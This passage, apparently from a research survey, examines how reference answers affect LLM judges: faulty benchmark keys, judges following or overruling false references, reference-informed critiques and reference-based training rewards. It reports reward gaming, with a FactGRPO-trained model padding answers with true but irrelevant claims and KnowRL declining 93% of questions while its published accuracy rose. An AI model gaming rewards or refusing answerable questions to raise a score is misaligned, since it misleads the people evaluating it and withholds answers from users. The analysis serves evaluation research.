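P is the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The lower limit c allows for guessing. The upper limit d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. The researchers fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. This test shouldn't flag a hard question with a correct key, because the best models still match the key more often than the others.

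About 81% of the 874 items the method flagged had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. GPT-5.4 decided whether each label was wrong after combining the opinions of several strong models, so these percentages could miss errors that strong models share. Land and Bikel also found that new benchmarks often copy questions and their mistakes from old ones.

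Audits of Arabic benchmarks give lower error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that wrong answer keys limit the best achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. It also cites an audit of 14 benchmarks that removed up to 3.1% of the items in each. The Jais team's own audit used several models as judges. For about half of the items it removed, at least two judges identified the reference answer as the problem. The audit couldn't detect faults in items where all the selected models' answers had been marked correct.

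Many of these errors would be hard to spot at a glance. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes three kinds in a set of medical calculations. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have read a patient's hemoglobin value as albumin. In another, a program counted one item twice when adding up a coma score. A third question had no valid answer because it applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

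### Judges that follow a wrong reference

To test how a wrong reference affects a judge, Krumdick and colleagues edited their human-written references by hand, keeping the style but introducing an error that changed the final answer. For comparison, they also gave judges references from unrelated questions. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with the correct human-written references, 0.50 with unrelated references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with the subtly wrong ones.

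The judges did worse with wrong references than with none, by more than the margin of error. The difference between unrelated references and none was within that margin. With wrong references, the judges rejected many right answers and passed few wrong ones, as one would expect if they were following the references.

A plausible error in the reference probably does more harm than an irrelevant text because the judge can still compare the student's answer with it. If the reference for the triangle is a tidy derivation ending in 0, the judge can compare 0 with the student's 3 and reject the answer without checking the derivation. A paragraph about a telephone lease contains no area to compare, so the judge has to assess the answer some other way. But irrelevant text can also do harm. In Kumar and colleagues' test, an unrelated source document made the judge raise more false alarms than no source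 at all.

Wrong references did the most harm on questions that the judges could have graded without help. When the judge had itself answered the question correctly, kappa fell from 0.56 with no reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. When it hadn't, kappa was already low with no reference, at 0.22, and barely changed with a wrong one, at 0.24.

A judge that always followed the wrong references would have a kappa of about 0, the score for rejecting everything. It would reject every right answer for disagreeing with the reference, and nearly every wrong answer too, since few would contain the same mistake as the reference. The judges' observed kappa was 0.21, so they sometimes passed right answers despite the reference.

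Newer models also follow false references. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Each model marked the answers without a reference solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct answers in simple ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large or small. The table shows the average marking error as a share of the marks available.

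| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Every judge did much worse with a false solution than with none. Averaging the five judges' marks barely helped, because they all had the same false solution. Yeadon and colleagues describe five multi-mark questions on which every model gave zero to an answer that people had marked as fully correct.

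The prompt partly explains these results. It required the judges to compare each answer with the solution and be strict about what earned credit, although it also allowed credit for other clearly correct methods. The judges had to reply with only a mark, so they had no space to work through the physics. The study can't show whether they would have noticed the errors if they had reasoned first.

The judges' marks still put the answers in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between their averaged marks and the human marks was 0.85 when the judges had no solution and 0.77 when they had a false one. But each question had only one answer, so this doesn't show that a judge with a false solution could rank several students' answers to the same question.

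### Following wrong labels for speech

Judges may also follow a wrong reference when they can't perceive the evidence well enough to check it. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested this with six models that process sound. The judges listened to a clip and named either the speaker's emotion, from eight options, or the language, from four. The prompt also contained a label, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured how often a judge repeated a wrong label, which they call the reference-follow rate:

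RF = P(judge's answer = supplied label | supplied label is wrong)

A judge that picked at random among the wrong options would repeat the supplied wrong label with probability 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. That is 14% for emotion and 33% for language. The table gives each judge's highest rate across four placements of the wrong label in the prompt.

| Judge | Emotion: right from audio alone | Emotion: follows wrong label | Language: right from audio alone | Language: follows wrong label |
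|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 97% | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 57% | 36% | 33% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 41% | 99% | 89% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 17% | 25% | 3% | 11% |

Most judges often repeated wrong emotion labels but not wrong language labels, probably because they could recognise the language but not the emotion. Audio-Flamingo-3 is an exception. It recognised the language 99% of the time without a label, yet still repeated up to 89% of the wrong language labels. Only about 10% of Voxtral's replies on language contained a usable answer, and the researchers counted the rest as not following the label, so its low rate doesn't show that it judged independently.

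How often a judge follows a wrong label depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-Audio repeated 45% of wrong emotion labels when they came after the question and 99% when they appeared as a hint in the marking instructions. Park and colleagues also found that all six judges followed a wrong emotion label more often when it was presented as the output of a specialist classifier than when it was presented as an ordinary reference.

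### Judges that overrule the reference

Some judges instead reject the reference. In one example from Krumdick and colleagues, the edited reference confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o identified the mix-up in its critique and passed the correct candidate, even though the prompt said the reference was always right. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

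A judge can also overrule a reference that isn't wrong. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), people checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was about one possible reading. The candidate answer was a sensible explanation that the boy and girl have no names, and the judge passed it based on its own knowledge rather than the reference.

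Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, designed an experiment to measure how often this happens. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. They also prepared two candidate answers to each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement. For instance, one question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original answer is Gianluigi Buffon and one replacement is Jens Lehmann, which gives four pairings:

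| Reference | Candidate | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |

The expected verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference. Each question gives two verdicts for each reference, so with N questions, accuracy is:

ACC = expected verdicts / 2N

The researchers calculate this separately for original and swapped references, and subtract the second figure from the first. A gap of zero means that the judge follows false references as closely as true ones. A judge that ignored the reference and always graded by the truth would score 100% with the originals and 0% with the swaps. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with either.

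They made the swaps in two main ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same general type from another question. For the goalkeeper question, this produced "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Lehmann.

The table shows results for random swaps on science questions. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references.

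| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Accepts candidates that match the swap | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
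| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the candidates that matched a swapped reference, but it also rejected 85.5% of the true answers. It therefore seems to have used more than its own knowledge, mostly rejecting a candidate if either the reference or that knowledge contradicted it. The small reasoning version of Qwen accepted 93% of the matching candidates and 76% of the true answers, as if support from either one were enough. Both judges were close to 50% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

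Judges overruled the reference much less often when the swap was plausible. On the same science questions, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the candidates that matched a plausible swap and rejected 93.7% of the true answers. This helps reconcile the experiment with Krumdick and colleagues' results. Judges seem more likely to overrule an absurd reference and to follow one that is only slightly wrong. Real answer keys are more likely to contain slight errors than absurd ones.

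Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges' own knowledge caused the gap. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could make the comparison when the reference matched what they believed. The gap was larger when the swap named a very famous person than when it named an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly.

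### Do stronger judges or better prompts help?

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following swapped references and call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support the first claim if "larger" means only size. On science questions with random swaps, the gap was 42 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 49 for the 32B model and 58 for the 72B model.

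The second claim is too strong. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points on the science questions and no more than 2.8 on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version of the same size. Reasoning helped the 4B model less, reducing its gap only from 44.3 to 40.0. Some combination of capability and training can clearly solve most of the problem, at least if the goal is to make a judge follow the key.

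This is an improvement only if the evaluator wants the judge to follow the key. A judge like GPT-5, which accepts 98.8% of the candidates that match an absurd reference, would probably fail the student who gave the triangle's true area. The study that reported this figure counts following the reference as correct, but the physics study treated following a false solution as a mistake, and GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, had one of the largest errors there.

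The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the gap, in points, on science questions. A smaller gap means the model followed the reference more closely.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples of grading with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
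| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

A direct instruction to ignore outside knowledge reduced the gap on all four datasets, but a large gap remained. Examples made little difference. Asking for reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps and increased it for random ones on three of the four datasets.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed an expected verdict to an unexpected one. In every case, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. For example, one swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o marked the reference as incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. This is a failure to grade by the key, but the person who maintains the key could use the critique to see exactly what to fix.

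### Should a judge follow the key or object to it?

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow its instructions and grade by the reference, whatever it has learned elsewhere. The evaluator may have information the judge lacks. A fact may have changed since the judge was trained, or the question may be about an imaginary world where the usual facts don't hold. A judge that overrules the reference in these cases grades incorrectly.

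Following the key also makes mistakes easier to repair. If the key wrongly gives the area of the triangle as 0, a judge that follows it fails every student who answers 3, and someone can correct the key and grade them all again. If the judge overrules the key for some students but not others, the scores mix two standards and depend on which model did the judging.

This defence works only if someone eventually finds the error. A judge that always follows the reference makes that less likely, because a low score caused by a wrong key looks the same as one caused by a weak candidate. Before the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2's score of 14.4% on the faulty items counted as evidence about the model's ability. Errors matter even more in critiques, because a student or a model may act on them.

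How often an objection is justified depends on the error rates of both the key and the judge. As a rough model, suppose a share e of the references is wrong, and the judge knows the right answer to a share a of the questions. It objects whenever its own answer differs from the reference. To keep things simple, suppose also that when the judge and the reference are both wrong, they make the same mistake. The share of objections that are justified is then:

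e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

If 4% of the references are wrong and the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, only 14% of its objections to the references are justified. Letting it overrule them would correct the grading of 32 questions in every 1,000 but spoil the grading of 192. If the judge answers 99% of the questions correctly, about 80% of its objections are justified. In MT-Bench, 37.5% of the references had problems. At that error rate, even the judge with 80% accuracy would be right in 71% of its objections.

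Telling judges to always follow the key, or to always trust themselves, would therefore fail in some of these cases. A weak judge should rarely overrule a carefully checked key, but a strong judge may well be more reliable than an unchecked key written by a model. The judge could also do better than this model predicts by objecting only when it can point to a specific error. Anyone can confirm the missing minus sign in the triangle reference, while a claim without evidence that the reference has the wrong goalkeeper has to be looked up.

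### Reporting the conflict separately

A judge could grade by the reference and report any suspected error in a separate field. Krumdick and colleagues told their human markers to note any mistake they found in a reference but grade as if it were correct. They didn't give their AI judges the same instruction.

The closest test is Shah and colleagues' experiment, which gave judges an incomplete record of internet standards and an option to report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro used the option much, so adding it is not enough for most judges. The judges also had to choose between reporting the conflict and naming the error, and the test doesn't show what would happen if they could do both.

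A conflict may sometimes show up without a separate field. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested judges on two computer science exams after an instructor's edit had made the marking instructions conflict. On the first exam, the judges' scores departed from the marking scheme while their written comments kept following it. A program that compared the comments with the scores could have caught this. The edit caused a different kind of error on the second exam, so such a check might not work everywhere.

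A model can also audit the answer key before grading begins. In the Jais audit, each judge had to locate the fault in the question, the options or the reference answer, give a reason, suggest a fix and indicate whether the item was still usable. These details make an objection much quicker to check than a simple flag.

Someone still has to check the reference. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, had a separate model audit all 1,533 of its entries. The model flagged 443 as possibly having a serious defect. People checked samples of the flagged entries against the source and confirmed a defect in between half and three quarters of them, depending on the type. In the first round of the audit, the auditor's instructions had described part of the answer key wrongly, and correcting them removed more than 600 objections.

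Some disputes over a reference answer can't be settled. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, reviewed cases in which one system had answered confidently and scored zero. In about 95 entries that involve counting or listing, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the key couldn't be proved wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* left those answers unchanged and published a list of them so that users can see which verdicts depend on a disputed reference.

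## Do critiques written with a reference help models improve?

A critique can be accurate without leading to a better answer. The student in the earlier example forgot to subtract the overlap and answered 83 instead of 67. A judge with the reference answer can supply the right number, but the student may copy it without finding the mistake. The student may also spot the missing subtraction just by trying again, and then the critique gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

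To test whether a reference makes critiques more useful, researchers have to compare revisions made after critiques written with a reference, after critiques written without one, and after no critique.

### Critiques compared with plain retries

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) makes both comparisons with 13 open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. One model, the student, attempts a problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a second model, the teacher, is told to critique the attempt without revealing the answer. The student then tries again, up to a total of ten attempts. Every model took both roles, and in the main experiment no teacher had a reference answer or a worked solution.

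As a control, students also revised their work when told only to produce a corrected solution. The table shows the share of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged across students.

| Problems | Plain retries | Student's own critiques | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
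| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On Omni-MATH, plain retries raised the share of problems solved by 20.7 points over the first attempt, more than half of the 36.9-point rise with the best teacher.

The effect of students' own critiques varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Omni-MATH, these critiques beat plain retries for six of the 13 models and did worse for another six. Qwen3.5-9B solved 62.9% with its own critiques and 34.4% with plain retries, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 61.5% with its own critiques and 67.8% with plain retries.

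The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of outside critiques, because it uses each student's best teacher, chosen by results on the same problems. But the average over all teachers on Omni-MATH was 52.1%, 8 points above plain retries, so outside critiques did help.

The best teachers weren't always the best solvers. Gemma 4 26B solved only about 24% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, yet it was the best teacher for ten of the 13 students, including GPT-OSS-120B, which solved more than half on its first attempt. Gemma's first score may understate its ability, since it reached 67% with its own critiques. Improvement also depended far more on the student than on the teacher. Differences between students accounted for at least 80% of the variation in improvement on each set of problems, and differences between teachers for at most 13%.

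### Giving the teacher the answer or the solution

Cupiał and colleagues then gave some teachers a reference. They used the four Gemma 4 models in every combination of student and teacher, and scored each combination by:

AUC = (acc@1 + acc@2 + … + acc@10) / 10

Here acc@k is the share of problems solved within k attempts, so a student scores higher by solving problems sooner. A dash in the table means the researchers didn't test that combination.

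| Problems | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.428 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| Codeforces | 0.547 | – | 0.556 |
| Linguini | 0.151 | 0.331 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.303 | 0.328 | – |

The reference answer made a large difference only on Linguini, where the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. According to the researchers, a reference helps when the teacher couldn't otherwise work out the correction. On Codeforces, the teacher already saw which tests the student's program had failed, so the reference solution added little.

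On Omni-MATH, giving the teacher a worked solution was no better than giving it the final answer. This result is harder to explain, because a worked solution should help a teacher find the faulty step, and Ma and colleagues found that it made judges more accurate at grading proofs. Perhaps a teacher that knows the answer can reconstruct enough of the solution, or perhaps the students couldn't use the extra detail. The official solution may also have followed a different method from the student's. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

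A teacher with the answer may also give it away, so the student's next attempt may show only that it can copy. The researchers had a separate model read the solution, the student's attempt and the teacher's critique, then decide whether the critique leaked information that made the problem trivial. They tested this on Omni-MATH and Linguini with Gemma 4 26B as the student. The separate model flagged leaks in at most 5% of critiques, and the rate was lower when the teacher had no reference.

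That rate is per critique, and a student who fails nine times receives nine of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of the longest exchanges would contain a leak (1 − 0.95⁹). In this worst case, leaks could explain a good part of the gain on Linguini. Leaks are also hard to distinguish from helpful critiques. In one published exchange about a grid puzzle, the teacher listed the exact rotation needed in each part of the grid, so the student still had to draw the grid but no longer had to find the rule.

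Giving a model the right answer sometimes doesn't help it correct its mistakes. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems until it stopped improving. The model still failed all four of its attempts on about 29% of the training questions. It corrected 7.1% of these when told only that its solution was incorrect, and 6.9% when also given the right answer. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it corrected 55.4%, even though the critique contained no expert solution.

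The result with the right answer is odd, since the model could have copied that answer, and may be specific to this small model. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques in the main training runs, so besides being detailed, they may have helped by passing on a stronger model's mathematics.

The order was similar when Zhang and colleagues used the three kinds of critique during training. The best method that used only numerical scores averaged 42.7% on eight tests. Adding the bare verdict raised the average to 44.6%, the verdict with the right answer to 45.3%, and the step-by-step critique to 47.1%.

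### Critiques that make answers worse

In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the program ended each exchange as soon as the answer was right, so revising could never spoil a correct answer. Most deployed systems have no such check, so the judge decides what needs fixing. If the judge is wrong, the system may change something that was fine.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in October 2026. A model revised its own output after reading a critique from Gemini, and a program scored the result only afterwards. Their main test used IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The table gives the share of requirements met on IFEval and the share of correct answers on two other benchmarks, HaluEval for questions and GSM8K for arithmetic.

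| | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Critique from a judge without the task material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Critique from a judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The missing material was the instruction on IFEval, the arithmetic problem on GSM8K, and the supporting passage on HaluEval, where the judge still saw the question. The last row is a complete list of failed requirements on IFEval, but on GSM8K and HaluEval it is only a statement that the answer is wrong.

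On IFEval, critiques from the judge that couldn't see the instruction did much more harm than no critique. The model fixed 90 failures after these critiques, compared with 98 when told only to revise. But after the critiques it also broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds.

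The researchers also tried a more realistic test than hiding the whole instruction from the judge. The judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on length, format and wording, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. Acting on its critiques still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, to 14 points below the result of simply revising.

When the judge could see the instruction, its critiques no longer did harm, but they helped little. On the 300 responses, revising with these critiques gained 5.9 points, the same as revising without any. The judge still complained about 52% of the requirements that the response had met. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect of a critique depends on how many of its complaints are correct, though they reached this explanation after their original prediction had failed.

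The control matters in arithmetic, where telling the model to revise without a critique lowered its score from 88% to 69% because it changed 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. On IFEval, the model could check its work by rereading the instruction, but in arithmetic it had nothing new to consult once it had finished the calculation. Giving it the exact result, with no explanation, raised its score to 91% and did no harm, because the model left its correct answers alone. Even when the judge had seen the arithmetic problem, its critiques led the model to spoil 29 correct solutions and repair only 23 wrong ones, so a reliable verdict helped more here than a detailed critique.

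With the same material, critiques from Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Gemini's, raising the scores by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. The benefit of informed critiques therefore depended on the judge. Without the material, critiques from both judges lowered all three scores.

### Training on critiques written with a reference

Developers can also use a reference only during training. SCRIT did this for models that judge mathematics, and *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did it for agents that handled airline and retail customers or shopped on a simulated website, tasks that take many steps. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step a student model took, with access to information the student never saw, such as the correct actions and the grading criteria. For each wrong step, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action, and the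 student trained on both.

To measure the value of this information, the researchers took it away and repeated the training for three students on the customer service tasks. Success fell by 7.5 percentage points on average:

| Student | Before training | Expert without privileged information | Expert with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
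| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

Training on critiques written without a reference was still better than no training. But for both Gemma students, it was worse than training only on the corrected actions from an expert that had the reference, which gave 35.9% and 49.7%. The expert also used the reference to decide which steps were wrong and how to correct them, so the wording of the critiques doesn't fully explain the drop in performance without it.

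In a separate comparison, with privileged information available throughout, students trained only on critiques of their mistakes did better than students trained only on corrections in all eight combinations of student and benchmark. The average advantage was 5 points, though one combination accounted for almost half of the total advantage across the eight. When Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own steps, training on the results raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping. The reference can therefore be useful even when the critic is no stronger than the student.

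*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each attempt, a judge read the reference answer and the whole series of searches, then labelled each search good or bad. These labels became part of the model's reward, but the model never saw a written critique. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on four sets of questions, compared with 36.6% when the judge had no reference answer and 35.3% with no judge.

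The 1.8-point gain from the reference answer is weak evidence that the reference helps. Most of the gain comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where the score rose from 41.6% to 47.2%, or seven more correct answers. On the other three sets the average gain was about half a point, and on one the score fell. A larger judge that also had the reference answers produced a model that scored 40.8% on Bamboogle, so results on that set seem to vary a good deal by chance.

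Reference-guided verdicts can also train models on open-ended requests. Shi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B judge their own answers with the RefEval prompt, which had made small judges more accurate. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote reference answers to 60,000 requests for about $40, and the two models learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five answers to every request, used the reference to compare all ten possible pairs, and trained to prefer its best answer over its worst.

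Using references in the judging step raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with the same training without them. The results were about as good as with ArmoRM, a model trained specifically for scoring. Llama gained more from the earlier step of imitating the reference answers, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 25.0% to 53.9%. Further training raised it to 67.5% when the judging step didn't use references and 73.1% when it did.

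Both benchmarks have a language model compare the answers with GPT-4's, so a higher score may partly reflect a style that such judges rate highly. The gains also varied with the source of the references. With GPT-4o-mini's weaker references, Llama gained only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, and better judging alone is a hard way to explain the size of the second gain. Both models improved most clearly on coding and mathematics. Qwen gained less on creative requests, perhaps because one reference is a poor guide when many different answers would be good.

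### Rewards for claims that are true but irrelevant

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, including flaws in the way the score uses a reference. Amatya and colleagues found an example in FactGRPO, one of the five factuality methods they tested. Its main reward in their training was:

S / (1 + T)

Here T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that web search supports. A relevance judge could add at most 0.1, so a model could earn almost full marks with claims that are true but irrelevant to the question.

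When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it knew nothing about him and then explained what garden designers do, such as considering the climate and soil. The answer received a factuality reward of 0.93, the score for 13 or 14 claims that are all supported. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model instead described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

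Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of these claims. A model could therefore exploit the reward by adding them, but this doesn't show that FactGRPO's training taught this model to do so. The other methods that wrote long answers had such claims in up to 46% of their biographies, and some of those methods trained on quite different rewards. Amatya and colleagues also ran only about a tenth of the published training. The 36% may be too high, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of those labels, their consensus confirmed only 55%.

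A reward based on reference answers can encourage a different shortcut. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for trying is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds, so the model does better by refusing hard questions. The released version of KnowRL declined 93% of 500 factual questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but the published measure of accuracy, which leaves out refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%.

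### Using the reference to check the critic

All the critics so far that used a reference had it in their prompt. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method that withholds the reference from the critic and uses it to check the critic's judgments. One model writes a biography, and the critic picks one claim in it that it thinks is probably wrong. A separate checker uses FActScore to check the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns a point, and if it is right, the writer does. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new kinds of mistakes as the writer improves.

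*RLAC* trains models without checking every claim. With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of supported facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The reduction in checks is more convincing than the 2.2-point lead over FactTune-FS, which is small for a test on 50 people. The biographies from *RLAC* also had slightly fewer supported facts, 24.3 on average compared with 25.1.

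The gains depended on the outside check. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ended at 60.7%, slightly below its starting score of 61.9%. Training the critic alongside the smaller model led to more supported facts per biography than using a critic that never changed (21.6 instead of 17.8), but a slightly lower score (81.7% instead of 82.5%). The model scored higher with the unchanging critic because it wrote less.

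An outside check also protects the writer from some of the false alarms that did so much damage in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, because the critic gains nothing by objecting to a fact that Wikipedia confirms. Since FActScore checks claims against the person's own article, it would probably reject general remarks about garden designers that a web search would support. This could also teach the writer to leave out true facts that the article doesn't mention.
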